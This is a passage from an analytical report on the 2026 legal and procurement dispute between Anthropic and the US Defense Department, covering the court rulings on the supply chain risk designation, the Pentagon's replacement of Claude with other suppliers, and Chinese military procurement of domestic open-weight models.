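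Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer or employer than when it uses its power over the public. Lin decided that this did not apply because the orders went far beyond ending a contract. Her March ruling noted that they would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. She added that Anthropic would win even under the standard more lenient to the government. At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

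Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. In her view, the company could easily have corrected the Department's central mistake, the belief that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. She relied in part on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier involving Hesai, which the government had listed as a Chinese military company. The court required advance notice unless the government showed a specific need for urgency, and Lin found that the Department had shown none.

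Lin reasoned that under the 2010 law, an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system is someone who acts covertly, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left distrust as the only reason for singling out Anthropic, and she found no evidence that the company had tried or planned to sabotage anything.

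The Department also skipped steps. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said a 2025 reorganization had given the task to his office. Hegseth sent the same letter to six congressional committees and did not discuss a milder measure in it. The government admitted procedural errors but called them harmless.

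The Department's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the danger of a tampered update. He also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei had called OpenAI's safety arrangement with the Pentagon "safety theater". The memo might help explain the Department's distrust, but the article about it was dated March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and noted that the government was by then discussing work with Anthropic on the company's new Mythos model.

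But Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for five agencies that had taken only interim steps to stop using Claude.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department

The D.C. Circuit had shown some sympathy for the Department early in the case. On April 8, it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered Anthropic's challenge. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war.

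At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said a model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao formed the majority in the court's September 25 decision, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority held that a supply chain risk under the 2018 law does not require a hostile motive. In its words, the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under these definitions,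 a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks could do both.

The statute's wording gives this reading some support. Congress placed "maliciously" before only one item on the list, the introduction of unwanted functions, though it could have placed it before all of them. The 2018 law also refers to "any person" where the 2010 law refers to "an adversary".

The majority then deferred to the Department's judgment on whether Claude posed such a risk. It cited the restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model, occasions when they had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the overseas operation. Lin had treated Anthropic's military usage limits as contract terms that the company could not enforce. The majority gave more weight to what Anthropic could do in training. Anthropic's evidence about remote access does not address that part of the Department's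 case.

On free speech, the majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation of AI. On process, it found that the Department had promptly told the company about the decision and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its brief that it had received the notice on March 4 but the determination only on March 19.

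Henderson argued in dissent that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She read the law's phrase "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it does not cover a supplier that states its terms openly.

She also wrote that, under the majority's definition, a contractor would pose "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" a product if it was willing and able to enforce limits that the Department considered unreasonable. An ordinary software license could then become a security threat because the Department disliked its terms. The majority's likely safeguard is the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure be reasonably available, but this is weak protection if judges also defer to the Department on those questions.

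The courts conflict partly because the two laws are worded differently. A company could openly "manipulate" a product without being an "adversary" who subverts it. The courts also reviewed different actions, since only Lin considered the President's order and Hegseth's ban on all commerce. It is therefore possible that the wider orders punished speech and that the narrower exclusion was lawful.

However, the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth designated Anthropic. Lin concluded that he was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that he was responding to a rejected contract term. The wording of the statutes cannot explain this disagreement, and he made both designations on March 3, after the same negotiations and public quarrel.

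For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling rejects the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Neither decision requires the Department to buy Claude.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the panel had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat. On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings for the executive branch, though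 three cases are a small sample.

### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the four weeks between the President's order and Lin's preliminary injunction on March 26. Several agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and GSA suspended it on USAi, a service that offers AI models to federal agencies. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use a Claude model.

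More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, and investors raised similar concerns. Defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. The damage had already spread beyond military work. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

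Anthropic's larger figures, including the billions of dollars in revenue it expected to lose in 2026, are forecasts. It also told Lin's court that if the full measures took effect, its revenue from defense contractors and other customers tied to the Department would fall by 50% to 100%. The government did not rebut these estimates with its own.

The government pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue and rising valuation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked the measures before most of that growth. Her reasoning is sound for the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic, which were in effect for only 27 days. It is less persuasive for the designation under the 2018 law, which stayed in force after April 8. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still reached $17 billion by the fall, so the company could evidently grow quickly without the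 Department's business, although it might have grown faster with it.

The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the money in April. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm but refused to suspend the designation.

Contractors may also restrict their use of Claude more than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor could legally keep Claude for unrelated work, but it would have to prove that none of Claude's output had entered a military project. For a company that depends on the Pentagon, it may be cheaper to stop using Claude altogether. A developer under a limited legal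 exclusion can therefore lose customers that the law allows it to keep.

### How government access becomes leverage

The government excluded Anthropic through many of the same channels that had given it access. Because GSA had agreed in August 2025 to offer Claude across the government, it could suspend Claude for many agencies at once six months later. The Department's removal order also covered the lists and marketplaces that its offices use to buy technology. The order required officials to write the prohibition into current and future contracts, so the partners that had brought Claude to military users had to stop providing it.

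An equally capable developer with no government business would have had less to lose, because it would have no clearance, no place on a federal purchasing list and no engineers working on military projects. But the government could still put pressure on it through its commercial customers. The 2018 law covers any supplier whose products contractors use in an agency's work, and many large companies are contractors.

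The threat of compulsion under the Defense Production Act is most useful against a developer whose model the government badly wants and cannot easily replace. If other suppliers are ready, as Hegseth said they were, exclusion is the more credible threat. A developer with a uniquely good model might therefore avoid exclusion but be ordered to supply the model. Lin's ruling did not decide whether the act would have allowed Hegseth to remove Anthropic's contract limits.

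The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could also affect developers that the Department currently favors. OpenAI says its classified agreement also has limits and that it runs its own safety software on the cloud service that supplies its models. If so, OpenAI has more technical ability to block a forbidden use than Anthropic had. The Department accepted those terms, so it has no reason now to call them a risk. But a future Secretary might consider them unreasonable, and under the majority's definition OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it meant no harm.

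Developers may respond to this possibility by making concessions before anyone threatens them. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. These groups supported Anthropic, and the effect of their fears is hard to measure because a company that quietly drops a restriction to protect its government business leaves no court record.

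The courts limited how far the government could go, but only a company able to keep litigating could benefit. Anthropic needed lawyers for two cases at once and enough revenue to survive while it waited. It got temporary relief from the wider bans in less than a month and a final ruling from Lin after six months. A startup that earned most of its income from military work might have accepted the Department's clause before either ruling.

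## How the Pentagon replaced Claude and what that shows about lock-in

Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* By early October, the Department said it had stopped using Claude. The switch was a test of lock-in, meaning how hard it is for a customer to change suppliers once its systems and staff depend on one.

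Claude was probably easier to replace because of the kind of work it did. Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown analyst and a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the Department used it much like a chatbot on top of existing software, not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. A source quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* said its main task was sorting and summarizing intelligence reports. Another good model can take over that job fairly quickly. An agent that had spent a year placing orders across several supply systems would be harder to remove, so the military could become more locked in as it adopts agents.

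Officials expected some difficulty. In mid-February, a senior administration official said any break would require "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Department was already arranging alternatives. xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified systems by February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline, according to a source cited in Warren's July letter.

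### OpenAI's agreement for classified work

OpenAI signed its agreement on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The contract lets the Department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused. OpenAI still says its agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's did, citing its cloud-only service, safety software and cleared staff, whereas Anthropic had relied mainly on its contract.

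OpenAI's contractual limit on autonomous weapons is narrower than the one Anthropic wanted. It bars the models from independently directing such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule required human control of a particular weapon, this clause would not stop the models from directing it. Anthropic's limit would have applied whatever the rules said. The main Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked the Department how it decides what is appropriate.

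OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Department could not loosen the limit by changing its policy later. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that determines when a human has to be in control.

OpenAI's technical argument is stronger. A fully autonomous drone would need a model on board in case it lost its connection, and the agreement covers only models in the cloud. But a cloud model could choose a target and send it to a connected weapon. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to rely on its safety software, its staff and the contract.

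The Department gave OpenAI surveillance limits close to those Anthropic had sought. The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, after criticism from the public and OpenAI's employees, the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Amodei had warned that the government could legally buy such data and analyze it in bulk with AI, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The new text still covers only "deliberate" surveillance, and Warren asked whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance.

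It is hard to tell whether Anthropic could have had the same deal. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted a compromise that Anthropic had been offered and had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. But he was responding to the original agreement, before the March addition. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach a deal. It had asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

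### The May agreements and the policy of several suppliers

On May 1, the Department announced agreements to put more companies' technology on its classified networks, initially naming OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists only the first seven, while the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* and Warren's letter two months later list all eight.

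The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for Secret data, and "Impact Level 7", a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson said some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Department did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay.

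The Department had eight suppliers, but for the hardest work it had closer to three realistic alternatives to Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, described the suppliers as a mix of open-source developers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. An infrastructure company can host a model without having a competitive one of its own, and Reflection had yet to release one. According to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), the candidates the Department was testing in June came from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

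The Department says it wants several suppliers to prevent "AI vendor lock", which fits Michael's worry that a sole supplier might fall behind. A second supplier also strengthens the Department's position in negotiations with the first. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections, and she criticizes the Department for using other suppliers as pressure. Ordinary businesses also use competitors' offers to get better terms, but here the terms concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons as well as price.

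### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, developed separately. It opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was its only frontier model until August 31, 2026, when the portal added ChatGPT and Grok, which, like Gemini, operate there at Impact Level 5. Vincent reported that the dispute ended a plan to add Claude.

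Before August, the Department was trying to end its reliance on one model for classified work while depending on one company for the AI tool it offered to most of its staff. Gemini's head start could help Google if users have saved their work there or learned how to prompt it. But the other two models are now available on the same portal, so users can at least try them without moving to a new system.

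In the portal's first five months, 1.3 million people used it, about 43% of those eligible. They wrote "tens of millions" of prompts. If that means 20 million to 100 million, each person wrote an average of 15 to 77 prompts over the five months, so many people probably used the portal only occasionally.

Some use was also compulsory. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring work to the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. User counts under such a rule are weak evidence of which model people would choose. Light users should also find it easier to switch models, because someone who asks a few questions a month has few habits to change.

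### How long the removal took

The Department twice postponed its deadline for removing Claude, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports.

| Date in 2026 | Order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out | August 27 |
| March 6 | Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies orders removal within 180 days | September 2 |
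| April 2 | Davies issues a second memo that restarts the 180 days | September 29 |

The second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Davies issued it a week after a federal judge temporarily blocked some of the government's measures, which may explain the omission and the new date.

Davies told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. An office could ask to keep Claude past the deadline, but only for essential national-security work with "no viable alternative", and it had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected a "flurry of waiver requests" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). The number of exemptions Davies granted would be one of the best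 measures of lock-in, but it is not public.

Administrative work took up much of the time. The Air Force's own order was less than a page long, but the service did not issue it until May 21, 49 days after the second memo. On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a formal notice asking them to report any use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. By then, more than half of the 180 days had passed, though some contractors had received earlier notices.

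When Michael gave his 90% estimate on September 10, he said the Department would finish by the end of the month and had moved all of Palantir's work, including Maven, "months ago". He did not say what the 90% measured, which could be systems, users or prompt volume. The remaining 10% may have included the hardest cases.

The Department appears to have finished a few days late. On October 5, *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026) cited a BBC report that the Department had completely stopped using Claude. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reported that several sources had told the BBC the military was still using Claude into early October, including for operations against Iran. This is compatible with Michael's account if those operations relied on systems other than Maven, but it suggests that the last 10% included important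 work.

The change took a little over seven months from Hegseth's announcement, less than half of the 18 months the government spent vetting Anthropic for its Top Secret clearance.

### What the Department lost by switching

Replacing a model takes longer than removing one and installing another, a step that a source close to Palantir called "simple." The new model needs security approval before it can run on a classified network, and Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Maven also used prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Someone had to test each of these with the new model and rewrite any that no longer worked.

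The Department has not published what replacing Claude cost. New contracts with OpenAI or xAI would show only part of it, because much of the expense is staff time. If each of the 20,000 people who were using Maven in May 2025 spent one working day learning how the new model behaves, that would take 80 person-years, at 250 working days a year.

For contractors, even making an accurate list of the Anthropic products they used could take a lot of work, because a supplier might have built Claude into a program without making this obvious. Turner noted that contractors might also struggle to exclude open-source code that came from Anthropic. These difficulties came more from the ban on Anthropic than from the change of model, because a customer that merely preferred ChatGPT would not need to search its suppliers' software for Claude.

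Anthropic eased the transition by offering to supply its models at a "nominal cost", with help from its engineers, for as long as the Department needed. The episode therefore does not show what would happen if a supplier refused to cooperate. Although Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off, it could have withdrawn its engineers and refused to help fix problems.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Michael, who has an interest in the dispute, said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. But Claude stayed fixed once installed, so users may have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude. Even a sincere preference might not show which developer had the better current model.

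The strongest testimony for Claude, from an unnamed official who worked twelve times as fast with it at home, also provides almost no evidence of what the military lost when it removed Claude from classified systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which had never offered Claude.

Kahn also raised the concern that switching models could make work less reliable for a while, even if the new model is better overall. People who have used one model for months learn where it tends to go wrong. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the new model's different ones. People with the most elaborate ways of working with Claude would have the most to relearn.

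A fair comparison would give current versions of each model the same military tasks and have analysts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The Department may have done this, since it tests models before approving them. Warren asked what internal tests it uses to compare the accuracy of different providers' models, but the Department's public evidence of success at that point was the number of people using AI.

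### Replacing one developer and replacing the group

The episode is good evidence that a developer cannot count on lock-in to protect its place in the military for long. Anthropic had more than a year's head start on classified networks, a popular product and a role in an active war. But the Department replaced it within months once other developers had models of similar quality and permission to run them.

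The seven months it took to replace Claude may understate how hard it usually is to displace a supplier, because the President and the Secretary of Defense had ordered the change and offices had to comply even if they thought Claude was better. Without such an order, an office that was only somewhat dissatisfied might have kept Claude for years to avoid the trouble of switching. On the other hand, purely technical lock-in may have been weaker than the seven months suggest, since orders took weeks to pass down through the Department and Maven switched well before everything else.

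A developer with a capability nobody else can match may be in a much stronger position. On the day of the May announcement, Michael said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but called Mythos, its model with advanced cyber abilities, "a separate national security moment". Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, was using Mythos despite the ban. If so, officials were willing to make an exception for a model they could not easily replace. That advantage came from the model's quality, so it would disappear once a rival caught up.

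The approved developers are harder to replace as a group than individually. The Department can move work from OpenAI to Google or xAI, but giving up all of them would leave it with older software or open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by several months. The Department also plans a working group with leaders from frontier developers and cloud providers to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. OpenAI says it will take part. An equally capable developer outside the approved group might have no say in those discussions.

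Still, the members compete with one another, which makes it hard for them to use this position together. When Anthropic held out for stricter terms, OpenAI signed its own agreement the same day. Each member can also lose its place. A bipartisan group of former officials argued in a court brief that the ruling against Anthropic would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

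If the developers all trained their models to refuse the same requests, they could limit what the military does without agreeing to act together. Switching suppliers would not get the Department a model that accepted those requests. It would have to persuade a developer to train one differently, or retrain an open-weight model itself. OpenAI says several other frontier developers generally share its limits.

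## Chinese military use of domestic models compared with the American awards

OpenAI does not publish the parameters of its best models, so the Pentagon had to negotiate with the company before it could run them on classified networks. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) can often skip that step. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's website, notes that most Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. A military unit can have a contractor install one of these models without telling the developer. The Chinese military can therefore use a company's model even if that company has no military customers.

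### What the purchasing records cover

Most of the public evidence comes from the PLA's purchasing notices. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied both requests for proposals, in which a unit describes what it wants to buy, and award notices, which name the winner.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. PLA units wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, find American ships and submarines, help choose targets, and generate deepfakes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments and prototypes. The paper found no requests for major weapons systems.

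The figure of 9,000 includes work on robots, image recognition, virtual reality and data management as well as language models. Outsiders would find the quotations hard to check, since the requests are no longer online and the paper omits references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

Award notices are better evidence of who supplies the PLA. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. They found 1,560 organizations that won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. Of those 338, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", which the study defines as companies that report no state ownership. They relied on companies' own disclosures, and they think many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

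Nontraditional vendors made up 72% of the 338 suppliers but won only 26% of the money awarded to them, counting only the notices that gave a price. Nontraditional vendors received $100.8 million, compared with $242.9 million for state-owned companies and $43.4 million for universities and research institutes. The average contract for a state-owned company was worth about $747,000, more than four times the average for a nontraditional vendor. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions linked to the defense sector. Most repeat suppliers report no state ownership, but it is misleading to conclude from this that private firms do most of the work.

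The 2,090 Chinese notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The Pentagon committed almost eight times that average to each of its four developers at signing. This comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because the notices leave out classified contracts.

CSET has also been studying the PLA's purchases of language models. In April 2026, two of its researchers published some examples from this work, which they described as forthcoming.

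### Requests that name a particular model

Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. Its October 2025 investigation, which The Jerusalem Post republished, also drew on work by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Cheung had analyzed several hundred tenders from a six-month period.

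Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports "dozens" of procurement documents calling for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders, so the Reuters count of a dozen is more reliable. Even Jamestown's larger number is a tiny part of the PLA's purchasing, since the procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months, though most are presumably unrelated to AI.

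Later evidence covers more developers. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests for models developed by DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report with further examples, which IANS summarizes in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

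| Date | What the military wanted | Models named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that staff could adapt on a military office network | GLM, from the developer Zhipu | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber range, where personnel practice attacks on computer systems | DeepSeek "and other large models" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling | DeepSeek and Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
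| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek and Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models | IANS |

Some of these documents may describe the same project. The House committees cite a July notice for a DeepSeek cyber range that uses the same phrases as the March 2025 request, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Adding up the examples from different studies could therefore count some projects twice.

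DeepSeek appeared in twelve tenders and Qwen in one, which suggests that the PLA preferred DeepSeek in 2025, but the sample is very small. By 2026 at least some buyers wanted equipment that could run several companies' models. A unit with such equipment can change models without buying new servers, although it would still have to retest its prompts.

### How much of this is in use

A request shows that a unit wanted something, and an award shows that it chose a supplier. Patents and research papers show that someone had an idea or ran a test. None of these documents shows that soldiers ever used the resulting system.

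In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, unveiled the P60, a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek that can carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 kilometers per hour. The unveiling is evidence that the system exists, but Norinco had an interest in making it sound impressive, and the event does not show that the PLA bought it.

The evidence for intelligence work is mostly indirect. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judges it "likely" that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence. That judgment rests on a Chinese defense contractor's claim that it supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analyzing public information. Haver cautions that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well the tools work.

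PLA patent applications describe tools that write intelligence reports from public sources, process satellite images and extract events from text. In December 2024 a state-owned defense institute proposed a military language model trained on five kinds of intelligence, including reports from human sources and intercepted signals. A year earlier, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science had identified a likely obstacle, a shortage of suitable training material, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of training models on state secrets.

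Some of the published performance claims are hard to interpret. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That is about 208 scenarios a second. It would be hard for a language model to write even a short analysis of each one at that speed, so ordinary simulation software may have done most of the assessment. Reuters could not verify the claim.

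Military researchers also disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Supporters at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology say it needs less computing power and could help commanders interpret radar and radio signals faster. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy say that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small unmanned vehicles, and that V3, which they consider more compact, sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. DeepSeek published R1 and V3 at the same size, so the academy's experts may have been comparing reduced versions.

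The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The public evidence of American use is stronger, since US officials told reporters that they had used Maven, with Claude inside it, to choose targets in Iran. This difference may partly be because the United States has been fighting a war that reporters cover closely, while China has not and treats the deployment of its AI weapons as a state secret.

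### How a downloaded model reaches a military network

A contractor can copy an open-weight model onto servers with no internet connection, run it there, fine-tune it on military documents, connect it to a military unit's databases and build the interface that officers use. The prompts and answers stay on the military's network, so the developer sees none of them.

This can take little equipment. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100 chips wanted to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits within the 160 gigabytes of memory on two H100s. Sixteen chips could therefore run several copies or help adapt the model to the laboratory's research. The laboratory would need engineers who understood the model, but they would not have to work for DeepSeek.

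Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private firm with 266 employees in Taiyuan, a city in China's coal belt, is a good example of the companies that do this work. It may work on classified projects, and according to the Jamestown Foundation, it won one of the largest PLA contracts for tools that use DeepSeek. It builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors and AI chips, and advertises its domestically produced parts. It also sells to a state-owned aerospace group.

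Like Palantir, 100 Trust has the customer and the necessary approval, while another company makes the model. But Jamestown says 100 Trust's defense contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi, are for AI hardware. A company that mainly supplies servers would be easier to replace than Palantir, because officers use Palantir's software every day.

The PLA has already shown that it can do without 100 Trust, at least for a while. On February 8, 2026, it banned the company from all military procurement for a year for submitting false documents with a bid, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article by the policy analyst Charles Sun reposted on QOSHE. The ban also covered the company's legal representative and the agent who handled the bid. DeepSeek had no part in the offense, and the notice does not prevent another contractor from installing the same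 DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek may have earned nothing from the PLA's use of its models. Airbnb and DoorDash, which have used Chinese models, told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA contractor could likewise download the same model files and owe the developer nothing. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), some developers' newer licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. It is unclear whether any developer would enforce such a license against a PLA contractor.

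A ban on military use is also very hard to enforce once a model is public. In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities published a study adapting Meta's Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's rules still prohibited military use at the time. Keeping a model's parameters secret gives a developer more control, but not enough to prevent all military use. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems.

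Developers may still benefit indirectly. A model that the military prefers could gain prestige with other government customers, and companies that adapt it may publish improvements that the developer can use. Luong describes such a loop, in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. But the loop is unlikely to include work on classified networks, because secrecy rules would probably stop a PLA contractor that corrects a fault in a DeepSeek model from telling the company how.

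Some Chinese AI companies are closer to the military. iFlytek Digital won 20 AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than any other nontraditional vendor, including one for speech processing and translation and one for a decision-support system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among the main beneficiaries of the new ownership. A company in that position can learn directly from military customers, much as the American developers hope to do.

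Zhipu may also have direct contact with the military. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS, the committees were moderately confident that the visits indicated a link between the unit and Zhipu, but their report did not describe the conversations. The visits could have been about a joint project, a purchase, or something the unit wanted from Zhipu. Only a joint project would clearly give Zhipu the kind of knowledge that the American awards promise.

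### Military-civil fusion and the duty to assist

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of bringing the civilian economy and the defense sector closer, so that the PLA can use civilian technology and more companies compete for its contracts. Its roots go back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the current term in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made the policy a central part of defense planning. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the government's goals.

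The policy works partly through ordinary incentives. Winning a public contract can lead to others that the PLA offers only by invitation, much as an American prototype contract can lead to a production contract without new bids. Registered military suppliers can also receive subsidies. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden has benefited from several parts of the policy. A former engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, two regional governments invested in it, and it later sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force. This was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system.

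The Pentagon thinks China's policy of military-civil fusion is working. In a December 2025 report cited by DefenseScoop (2025), officials wrote that the policy gives the PLA an opportunity to put recent private-sector advances in AI into military systems. They said language models could help with cyber operations, military decisions and influence campaigns. McFaul and colleagues, however, could not tell whether the policy had produced the many newer suppliers they found or whether China's technology industry had simply grown.

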